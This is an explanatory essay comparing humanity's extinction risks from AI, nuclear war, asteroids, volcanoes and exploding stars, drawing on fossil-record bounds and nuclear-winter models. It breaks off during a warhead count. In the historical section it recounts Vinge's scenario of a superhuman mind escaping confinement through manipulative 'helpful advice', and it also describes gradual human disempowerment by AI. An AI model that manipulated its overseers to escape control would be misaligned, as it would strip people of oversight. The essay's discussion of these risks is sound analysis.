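# Could humanity be displaced by its own technology? The risk compared with nuclear war, asteroid impact and other threats

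## The claim, its history and the terms needed to assess it

People who study human extinction usually sort its possible causes into natural risks, which would exist without human activity (asteroids, supervolcanoes), and human-made risks, which would not (nuclear war, engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence (AI)). Many of them, including the well-known British astronomer Martin Rees, think the human-made risks are now much larger, and some put AI above all the others. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that Rees co-founded, quotes a newspaper interviewer's summary of his view: scientists know the odds of an asteroid strike, which are very long, and "the biggest threat is our own ingenuity".

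The line between the two groups is a little blurred. ÓhÉigeartaigh's (2025) research review, *Extinction of the human species*, groups naturally occurring pandemics with the human-caused threats because contact among people, and between people and their environment, contributes so much to their spread. A comparison of the two groups can therefore depend on how an author classifies pandemics such as influenza.

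### Three claims that travel together

Someone who calls technology the real danger may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does little for the others.

The broadest claim is that human-made risks exceed natural ones. Nuclear and biological weapons alone could make this true, even in a world without computers. A narrower claim is that AI is the largest of the human-made risks, and AI researchers openly disagree about it. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe a wild guess but thinks one is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The third claim is that machines could displace humans without any disaster, by gradually taking over work and decisions while everybody stays alive. A person could believe this and still put the chance of AI killing everyone at zero.

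Craters and fossils help in comparing AI with natural threats, but they do not help decide whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear war. That requires comparing weapons with some eighty years of history to machines that nobody has yet built. A death toll, whatever its size, is also the wrong measure of displacement.

### Extinction, collapse, displacement, disempowerment

*Extinction* means that no living human beings remain. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in all the environments people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. Humanity would also have to fail to learn of the threat and respond in time. An asteroid that killed everyone would cause extinction without displacement, because no machine would take humanity's place.

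*Collapse* means the loss of organised civilisation worldwide, with some humans still alive. A nuclear war followed by years of failed harvests might destroy every functioning state but leave farming villages in the far south. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Collapse can also be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that two catastrophes with similar losses can lead to very different futures if only one leaves survivors with the knowledge and coordination they need to rebuild. A society that has not recovered after two centuries may still do so later.

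*Displacement* means that machines take over the economic role, influence or resources of humans, whether or not anyone dies. People can be displaced without losing control. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robot industries in a free market to price humans out of food and space, but he thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the industries and supporting people "in high style on the fruits of robot labor". Humans would then keep their political role despite having lost their economic one. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes the passage.

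*Disempowerment* means that humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over its own future. It differs from extinction and collapse because the population could remain large and prosperous throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a possible route in which institutions hand decisions to automated systems because the systems seem more reliable. Each handover is reasonable taken alone, but together they weaken the bodies through which people could object or change course. Permanence is the hard part to establish, because people delegate decisions constantly and keep the means to take them back. Anyone who warns of disempowerment has to explain why those means would disappear for good.

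*Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, including disempowerment and a collapse without recovery. (It is disputed whether extinction would be such a loss if machine successors carried on civilisation.) A person's probability for existential catastrophe can never be lower than their probability for extinction over the same period, and it may be far higher. People tend to blur this distinction in public discussion. AI researchers exchange estimates of "p(doom)", but Scribner found that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

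### The idea from 1863 to 2026

In the early version of the idea, machines displaced humans without killing them. The English writer Samuel Butler set it out in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, signed Cellarius. He argued that machines were evolving much as animals had, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote, and in the course of ages humans would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought humans might well be better off, because the machines would need people to feed them, mend them and above all build more of them, and so would treat people kindly. Butler allowed that machines might one day reproduce without help, but he thought this very remote. He closed by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that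 if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing returned to humanity's loss of standing. He warned that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments, humans should, as a species, "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

Butler had based his reassurance on machines' dependence on people, but the statistician I. J. Good described how that dependence could end. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, leading to an "explosion". This might end in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He sounded more hopeful in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent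 Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, and thought that people would never have to invent anything else after it, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

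In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes Good at length and complains that Good did not pursue the disturbing consequences. Vinge predicted that technology would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered physical extinction one possible way for the human era to end, and perhaps not the scariest.

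Vinge was pessimistic for two reasons. First, each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country that forbids the advance merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Second, confinement would fail, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. He also acknowledged that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude, and the runaway might never come.

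Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, widened the worry beyond AI in 2000. Joy argued that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can copy themselves, whereas "a bomb is blown up only once". Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies might need only knowledge, which small groups can acquire. Joy was ranking human-made risks against one another, and not all of his argument has held up. He thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, tiny machines that build things atom by atom, quite likely within twenty years, but it did not come in that time. When he took his fears to Danny Hillis, a computer designer he admired, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That answer has some force against a fear of sudden death, but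 it comes close to conceding that humanity could be displaced, since displacement could be gradual too.

The most often repeated number comes from Rees, whose 2003 book gave odds "no better than 50-50 that our present civilisation on earth will survive" the century. The wording is from *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review by Tickell, who had more faith in human good sense. The estimate is about collapse, but a reader would naturally take the book's British subtitle, *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, to mean extinction. Rees did also warn of something worse, that technology could foreclose life's human and post-human future "through malign intent, or just through misadventure" (quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Scientists*), but he gave no odds for it.

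By 2023 the heads of AI companies were saying something similar. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The signatories made a limited claim, putting AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war without giving a probability or ranking it first. The release's headline went further, describing the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

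In September 2026 staff at Anthropic did place AI first among the threats. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on the early training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that two colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a phrase that also covers unspecified outcomes other than extinction.

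Critics answer that such talk is hype that raises the companies' valuations and invites regulation that would favour the incumbents. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt and said that senior people express more fear in private than in the press. If he is right, the fear is sincere, but sincere people can still misjudge the size of a risk. VandeHei and Allen take the warnings seriously but call them "impossible to validate or appraise".

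### Turning a threat into a probability

One way to appraise such a claim is to break it into steps and ask for evidence on each:

**probability of extinction = probability of the event × probability that it causes collapse × probability that nobody survives or recovers**

Each factor after the first is the conditional probability of that step, given that the previous step has happened. The last factor covers both immediate death and a small group of survivors that gradually dies out. If survivors lived on in permanent poverty, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. If an event kills everyone at once, there is no separate stage of collapse, so the middle factor is 1.

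An example with invented numbers shows why the steps matter. Suppose a war has a 1 in 5 chance of happening this century, a 1 in 10 chance of causing collapse if it does, and a 1 in 100 chance that nobody then survives. Multiplied together, these give a 1 in 5,000 risk of extinction. Now suppose an engineered disease has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of release, but a 1 in 2 chance at each of the later steps. Its risk of extinction is 1 in 4,000, slightly higher than the war's, even though the war is 200 times more likely to happen.

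The chain has two gaps. It takes threats one at a time, although a nuclear war, in ÓhÉigeartaigh's judgement, would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to anything else. It also starts from an event, and gradual disempowerment may not have one. Sienicki and Sienicki deal with this by adding a separate branch:

**probability of existential catastrophe = C × (1 − Q) + D**

C is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, Q is the probability of avoiding every permanent bad outcome after such a catastrophe, and D is the probability of reaching a permanent bad outcome without a catastrophe. Leaving out D assumes that it is zero, and the paper requires that assumption to be explicit. The paper gives no values for any of the three.

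Differing time periods also complicate comparisons. A *standing risk* recurs every year at a roughly steady rate, as asteroid impacts do. If the chance of an event in one year is p, the chance of a hundred years without one is (1 − p)^100, so the chance of at least one event in a century is 1 − (1 − p)^100. With p at 1 in 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Multiplying the annual rate by a hundred gives 10%, which is close, but the shortcut fails for larger rates. At 1% a year it gives 100%, while the correct answer is about 63%. The formula assumes that the rate holds steady and that what happens in one year does not affect the next, assumptions that fit asteroid impacts better than wars.

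A *transition risk* comes from going through a change once. Joy quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan as saying that some civilizations that discover world-altering technology set limits and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. Writers on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, mostly describe a risk of this kind, tied to the first machines more capable than people. If there is an 80% chance that somebody builds such machines this century and a 5% chance that the first attempt is fatal, the century's risk is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. That averages about 0.04% a year, but the average is misleading because nearly all the danger would fall in the few years around the change. If things went well, most of the danger would then be gone, apart from any standing risk of misuse the machines left behind.

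The two kinds of risk also differ in how much we can learn from the absence of past catastrophes. Eight decades without a nuclear war are weak evidence about the yearly rate of nuclear war, but the absence of superhuman machines over the same period is no evidence about what would happen if someone built one.

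## What the geological and fossil record shows about natural extinction

*Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars for at least 200,000 years, which is much better evidence about natural risks than eighty years of surviving alongside nuclear weapons is about nuclear risks. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to set an upper bound on the rate of extinction from natural causes. It relies on the length of the record rather than a sum of known hazards because the record also covers hazards that nobody has thought of.

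### How survival puts a ceiling on the risk

Suppose the chance of natural extinction is the same small number r every year. The chance of surviving T years is then (1 − r)^T, by the same reasoning that gave the chance of a century without an asteroid impact. For small r this is very nearly

**chance of surviving T years = e^(−rT)**

where e is about 2.718. The oldest Ethiopian fossils of anatomically modern people date from about 195,000 years ago, and the authors take T as 200,000. If r were 1 in 14,000, rT would be 14.3 and the chance of lasting this long about 1 in 1.6 million. (The authors' unrounded rate is 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, nearer to 1 in 14,500, which gives one in a million.) They treat rates higher than that as all but impossible. At 1 in 87,000, rT is 2.3 and the chance of survival is 10%. Luck of that sort is quite ordinary, so they have only "modest confidence" that the true rate is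 lower.

Both figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. A rate of zero would fit the record best, and the method can only rule out rates that are too high to be believable. The 10% is not the probability that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000. Calculating that probability would require a prior view about which rates were plausible. Over a century, the two limits come to about 1 in 140 and 1 in 870, the first of which is not very reassuring.

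The longer humans have already survived, the lower the upper bound on their natural extinction rate. If a Moroccan fossil that may be 315,000 years old counts as a modern human, the extinction rate that would have given humanity a 10% chance of surviving this long is 1 in 137,000 a year. Counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers that rate to 1 in 870,000 a year, or 1 in 8,700 a century.

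ÓhÉigeartaigh's review quotes only the figure for the genus, which is the least reliable of the three. The genus has survived for two million years, but every species in it except ours died out. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare their bounds with extinction rates among other mammals, and the highest rate they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is well below the bounds based on 200,000 years of survival, but above the genus figure of 1 in 870,000. A cautious conclusion is that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, perhaps well below.

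### Only survivors can look back

Whatever the true rate of extinction, anyone who examines human history will find that humans have survived so far, because an extinct species cannot study its own past. If it takes a very long time after the first humans appear for people to learn to date fossils, then everyone able to examine the record will find a long history of survival, even if nearly all such species die out early.

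To test how much this matters, the paper adds "observerhood" to the model, the point at which a species can study its own past. It then calculates how likely a 200,000-year record is among species that reach it before dying out. In the simplest version, observerhood arrives by chance at a constant rate. If the expected wait is 20,000 years, the loosest bound rises only from 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. (The paper prints the rate for that wait as 2 × 10⁻⁴, but 1 in 20,000 is 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the results fit the latter.) As the expected wait grows without limit, the likelihood of an extinction rate r approaches e^(−rT) × (1 + rT), and the bounds loosen only to about 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 53,000 a year.

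Suppose species typically went extinct within 1,000 years but typically took a million years to produce observers. A few species would still produce them, but only by doing so unusually fast, and those observers would look back on about 1,000 years of history. Observers who find 200,000 years of history behind them probably do not come from a world that dangerous.

The argument fails if observers cannot arise early. If they always take 195,000 years to appear, every observer will find a record of survival at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years are evidence about the extinction rate. The paper responds that this objection requires too much certainty about how long observers take to appear. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), about 1 in 485 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that humanity could have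 been that lucky has little reason to rule out an equally lucky early start to science. The paper also cites art and advanced tools in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

That is a good answer, though nobody knows how quickly a species could go from making art to dating fossils. The comparison with other mammals helps here because their extinctions have little effect on whether humans are around to count them.

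### Past humans did not need a power grid

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, disputes a different assumption, that r has stayed the same. The hazards have changed little in 200,000 years, but the people exposed to them have changed a great deal. Various estimates suggest that a solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 occurs every 100 to 500 years, so our ancestors must have lived through hundreds of them unharmed. Today one could damage power networks, satellites and pipelines, and we can't predict the consequences from the survival of people who had none of these.

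The risk from disease is harder to judge from the past record, because a virus that once killed off a single isolated group, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now cross the world by air. Even small asteroids pose a new risk. Baum fears that a government could one day mistake an asteroid explosion for a nuclear attack, and counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an incoming object set off some kind of military reaction.

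The bound is no guide to the risk of civilisational collapse. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and the present global version is far younger, so there is no long record of survival from which to estimate that risk.

The bound on extinction holds up much better. To cause extinction, a failure of modern systems would have to kill even the people who depend on them least, and Baum's scenario for this assumes a future population with no subsistence farmers. Large numbers and a wide range of habitats also give people today protection that small early populations lacked. For a natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 on Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' loosest bound, or by 870 on their tightest. Nearly all of the danger would then come from human activity. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of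 no credible work that describes how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, but the long record is still less reliable for disease than for any other natural hazard.

### Asteroids

The table below shows the chance per century of each hazard separately, converted from intervals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected from earlier research. These are the chances that the event occurs, which is only the first step toward extinction, and most of the events would leave many people alive.

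| Event | Average interval | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid 1 km or more across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Impact of an asteroid 5 km or more across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of more than 1,000 cubic km (newer estimate) | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
| Flood basalt (vast, prolonged lava flows) | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
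| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

Asteroids differ from the other threats because astronomers can find them decades or centuries before they hit. In 1998 the US Congress ordered NASA to search for those more than a kilometre across, the size it took as the threshold for global catastrophe. Astronomers knew of about 200 at the time, roughly a fifth of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874, with an estimated 50 still to find. Particle.news' *NASA Warns 15,000 Medium Near-Earth Asteroids Remain Untracked* gives a newer count of 876. Baum wrote in 2022 that no detected object was on course to hit Earth.

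The search greatly reduced the estimated risk by showing where large asteroids are going. The table's figure of 1 in 5,000 is based on how often impacts happen, without knowledge of any particular asteroid's path. Once astronomers have tracked 95% of the large asteroids and found that they will miss, only the remaining 5% could hit, and the risk falls to about 1 in 100,000. This is close to the published estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century, which ÓhÉigeartaigh takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-authored the survival bound.

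The search is much less complete for smaller bodies. NASA counts 11,373 asteroids over 140 metres and estimates that about 14,000 more have yet to be found. One of these could devastate a region, but it would not threaten the species unless it set off something worse.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 showed how an impact warning tends to develop. *The 5 Most Alarming Near-Earth Asteroid Discoveries*, a popular roundup, puts its diameter at 53 to 67 metres. Astronomers found it in December 2024, and their first observations left a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Concern grew briefly, then faded as astronomers kept observing it.

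The impact probability for a newly found asteroid depends heavily on how little it has been observed, so a rise can be misleading. Early observations fix the orbit only loosely, and the asteroid's possible positions on a given date form a long band that includes Earth. As more observations shorten the band, Earth takes up a larger share of it and the probability rises. If the band then shrinks enough to exclude Earth, the probability drops to almost zero. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) describes how radar observations of a better-known asteroid, Apophis, in March 2021 helped cut the uncertainty in its 2029 position from hundreds of kilometres to a few, and ruled out the remaining impact scenarios, including one in 2068.

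Astronomers want to be able to deflect an asteroid that is on course to hit Earth. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-metre moon of the asteroid Didymos, at 14,000 miles an hour, and shortened the moon's orbit by about 33 minutes. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports that when the European probe Hera arrived in November 2026, it saw that a stadium-sized crater had flattened one face of Dimorphos, while other regions looked unchanged.

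So people can push a small asteroid, but a 10-kilometre one has nearly 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos. The Washington Times (2026) reported from a February conference that space officials have no means ready to deflect even an asteroid that could destroy a city. Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* describes a proposal by the physicists Philip Lubin and Alexander Cohen, who calculate that six months' warning and an arsenal of nuclear penetrators would be enough to blow up an asteroid as big as the one linked to the end of the dinosaurs, leaving only harmless pebbles. Their proposal is a calculation and a long way from a working defence.

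Researchers disagree about whether anyone would survive an impact by an asteroid of that size. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Ord for the view that it would threaten extinction. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, argues that a 10-kilometre asteroid would endanger large populations but leave safe places on Earth, and that extinction would take one of around 100 kilometres. That impact would release about 4.7 × 10²⁶ joules, enough to kill everything on the surface and boil the top 200 metres of the oceans. Extrapolating from known near-Earth asteroids, Salotti expects one such impact every 30 billion years or so, more than twice the age of the universe, though one method based on lunar craters gives a rate about ten times higher. A giant comet could arrive with less than six years' warning, but the chance of that this century is about 2 in a trillion. Salotti thinks the estimates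 could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred, but they would still be tiny.

This does not settle the 10-kilometre case. Salotti gives it a single sentence, citing earlier impact studies, and spends the rest of the analysis on the larger body. Baum considers the human consequences of large impacts very uncertain because few people have studied them closely. The answer depends mainly on whether some people could feed themselves through years of failed harvests, a question that also applies to nuclear winter.

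Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. Even if every such impact killed everybody, the risk would be 1 in 150,000 per century, before accounting for what asteroid surveys have found. Salotti counts four known near-Earth asteroids larger than 10 kilometres, while a standard formula predicts five, so there are probably very few left to discover.

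### Volcanoes and exploding stars

No survey of volcanoes matches the telescope surveys of asteroids, and even the frequency of the largest eruptions is uncertain. An older estimate was one eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres every 1.1 million years, while a 2018 study estimated one every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the newer rate exceeds their loosest bound on the yearly risk of extinction, but that bound is 1 in 14,000, which is slightly higher than 1 in 17,000. The newer rate is well above their stricter bound of 1 in 87,000, though, so human survival would be hard to explain if such eruptions usually killed everyone.

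At the newer rate, about twelve of these eruptions would have happened in our species' 200,000 years. If each had an even chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving them all would be e^(−5.9), or about 1 in 360. People survived with stone tools, so the chance of extinction from each eruption was evidently lower than that.

The most severe test was the eruption of Toba, in what is now Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. It threw out roughly ten times the minimum mass for a super-eruption. Researchers once thought it had nearly wiped out humanity, and some climate models gave global cooling of 8 to 17°C. Most later evidence suggests the effects were milder. Baum cites newer modelling with less than 4°C of cooling in the parts of Africa where humans lived, along with archaeological signs of survival in India. People in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most great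 apes also show no sharp fall in population at the time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans.

A brief disaster followed by a quick recovery could have escaped notice, since some of the climate records average over decades. Human survival in Africa 74,000 years ago is also weak evidence of how well today's world would cope, because goods now pass through the Strait of Malacca and semiconductors come from Taiwan, two places where researchers think an eruption could do disproportionate harm. Such an eruption could cause disruption and perhaps collapse, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause human extinction.

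Flood basalts are a better candidate. These lava flows last for hundreds of thousands of years and probably contributed significantly to three of the five great mass extinctions, but they begin only once every 20 to 30 million years.

Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts could make Earth much less habitable by stripping away much of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. No present technology could stop one. Published estimates of how often one occurs dangerously close to Earth range from once in 100 million years to once in 500 million, so these events add almost nothing to the risk for this century.

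### Dangers with a short record or none

The ceiling on natural extinction is reassuringly low because T is so large. For nuclear weapons, which date from 1945, T is only 81 years. The same formula and 10% standard that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural risks give a ceiling of about 1 in 35 a year for extinction by nuclear war. Baum makes a similar comparison using a rule of thumb for events that have never happened, which sets the yearly probability at 1/(3n) after n years without one. It gives about 2 in a million for natural extinction and about 4 in a thousand for nuclear weapons.

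That gap comes entirely from the lengths of the two records, so it does not measure how dangerous the weapons are. A harmless invention from 1945 would produce the same result.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they admit that this argument "relies far more on speculation". Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, Kennedy's lower figure would imply an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times their loosest upper bound on natural risk. But the one in a thousand is an assumption made for the example, Kennedy's odds were one man's judgement in a crisis, and the fossil record cannot improve either estimate.

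For machines more capable than people, T is zero, so e^(−rT) equals 1 for any r, and the formula sets no upper limit on r.

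## What climate models and near misses show about nuclear war

Eighty-one years without a second nuclear war set only a loose limit on the yearly chance of one, so researchers look for other evidence. Climate and crop models estimate what a war would do to people far from the explosions, and the record of false alarms and crises shows some of the ways a war could begin. The risk of extinction depends heavily on whether anyone would survive, and neither source provides much evidence about that.

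### From burning cities to failed harvests

If the more pessimistic climate models are right, most deaths in a large nuclear war would be from starvation. The cause would be *nuclear winter*, the global cooling that occurs when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight.

A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can ignite materials kilometres away. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review ordered by the US Congress, describes what follows. The blast wave puts out some fires and starts others in the rubble. Where there is enough fuel, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of rising air draws in wind from all sides and nearly everything inside burns. Hiroshima had a firestorm, while the fire at Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area, perhaps because hills shielded parts of the city and there was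 less to burn.

How long the smoke stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain and snow remove most of it in about a week. The stratosphere, which begins between 7 and 20 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so particles can stay there for years. Black soot also absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises further. Between January and March 2020, satellites tracked smoke from Australian wildfires rising this way from 14 to 30 kilometres.

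To estimate how soot from a nuclear war could cause famine, the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) put six different amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting weather to drive models of crops and fisheries. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the temperature over farmland falls by up to 1.5°C. With 150 million tonnes, it falls by up to 14.8°C, and the cooling lasts more than ten years. In the last ice age, the whole world was about 5°C colder than now. The calories supplied by the main crops fall by 7% with 5 million tonnes of soot, by up to half with 47 million and by about 90% with 150 million. Even a 7% fall would be larger than any since UN records began in 1961.

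| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

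The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. The often-quoted figures of more than 2 billion and more than 5 billion dead come from these scenarios.

The estimates of deaths from reduced harvests depend on assumptions about what people would do. These are that the world eats all its stored food in the first year, international food trade stops completely, and half of the grain that now feeds livestock goes to humans. Each country is then assumed to give as many people as it can 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to keep up normal activity, and the rest nothing.

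The estimate that 2.5 billion people would starve depends heavily on the trade assumption, so it is partly a forecast of how governments would behave. Even in that case, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, wasted none and gave people all the crops now fed to animals. That is unlikely after a nuclear war, and more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when food was plentiful.

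The estimate also leaves out the possibility that farmers might switch to hardier crops, which would save lives. But the crop model omits shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and the extra ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer would let through, all of which would raise the death toll.

### How high the smoke rises

The main scientific dispute is over an earlier step: how much soot rises above the weather. Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, modelled an India-Pakistan war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would enter the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, and found that the world cooled by about 1.25°C, with effects lasting roughly ten years.

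*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018) modelled the same war but simulated the fires themselves. The work was done at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far short of the earlier figure, but only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes rose above 12 kilometres. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

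The two teams largely agree about how the climate would cool once soot reached the upper troposphere. When Reisner and colleagues started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot there, they got cooling of up to about 2°C, similar to the earlier results.

Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. The Los Alamos team took its fuel quantities from an American suburb. The estimate of 5 million tonnes of soot assumed about 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant and bombs falling on very crowded districts. A suburb is a poor model for central Karachi or Mumbai, but a figure per inhabitant may also mislead if much of the fuel ends up under rubble and burns slowly.

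A third team, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), modeled both kinds of target in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated the individual smoke plumes and then fed the soot into a global model. ZME Science reports that they found cooling of 1 to 1.5°C if dense city districts burned, but little or none if only suburbs did. Fuel density could therefore explain much of the gap between the first two teams' results.

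This result also complicates a political explanation of the dispute. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) notes that university scientists have generally predicted severe cooling while weapons-laboratory scientists have doubted it, and argues that institutional interests shaped their judgement. But Wagman's co-authors include scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, and their result for dense cities is close to that of Robock and colleagues.

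Nobody can test the models on a burning city, but the Australian fires offer a rough check. The National Academies compared satellite estimates of the smoke the fires produced with estimates of the smoke that reached the stratosphere, and put the share at 28%, give or take 27 percentage points. If 28% of the soot in the Los Alamos team's simulation had risen that far, the total would have been about 1 million tonnes. That is nearly five times what the team found above 12 kilometres and a fifth of what Robock and colleagues assumed. The comparison is crude because the margin of error is almost as large as the estimate and forest fires differ from city fires. Smoke from cities, for example, may contain a larger share of black soot, which would make it rise faster.

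The Los Alamos study covers only a regional war, but if its result also held for a large one, the estimated famine would be far smaller. The team estimated that the soot reaching the stratosphere would be about 4% of the amount the earlier estimate put into the upper troposphere. Cutting Xia and colleagues' 150 million tonnes by the same proportion leaves about 7 million, close to their mildest case, in which 255 million people are at risk of hunger instead of 5.3 billion. But bigger bombs start bigger fires, which send smoke higher, so the true reduction could be much smaller.

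The National Academies committee found that the greatest uncertainties were the fires and their smoke, and how people would behave afterwards. It did no modelling of its own, left out fallout and did not choose between the teams. Ross expects a United Nations panel to publish a study in 2027.

### Fewer warheads and no treaty

Every estimate of the soot from a nuclear war starts with a number of warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 of those were deployed on missiles or with aircraft. The stockpiles had grown by roughly 130 warheads in a year, but the total fell slightly because Russia and the United States held fewer retired warheads.

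The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) lists 5,420 nuclear warheads for Russia and 5,042 for the United States, together 86% of the world total. China has 620, France 370, Britain 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60.

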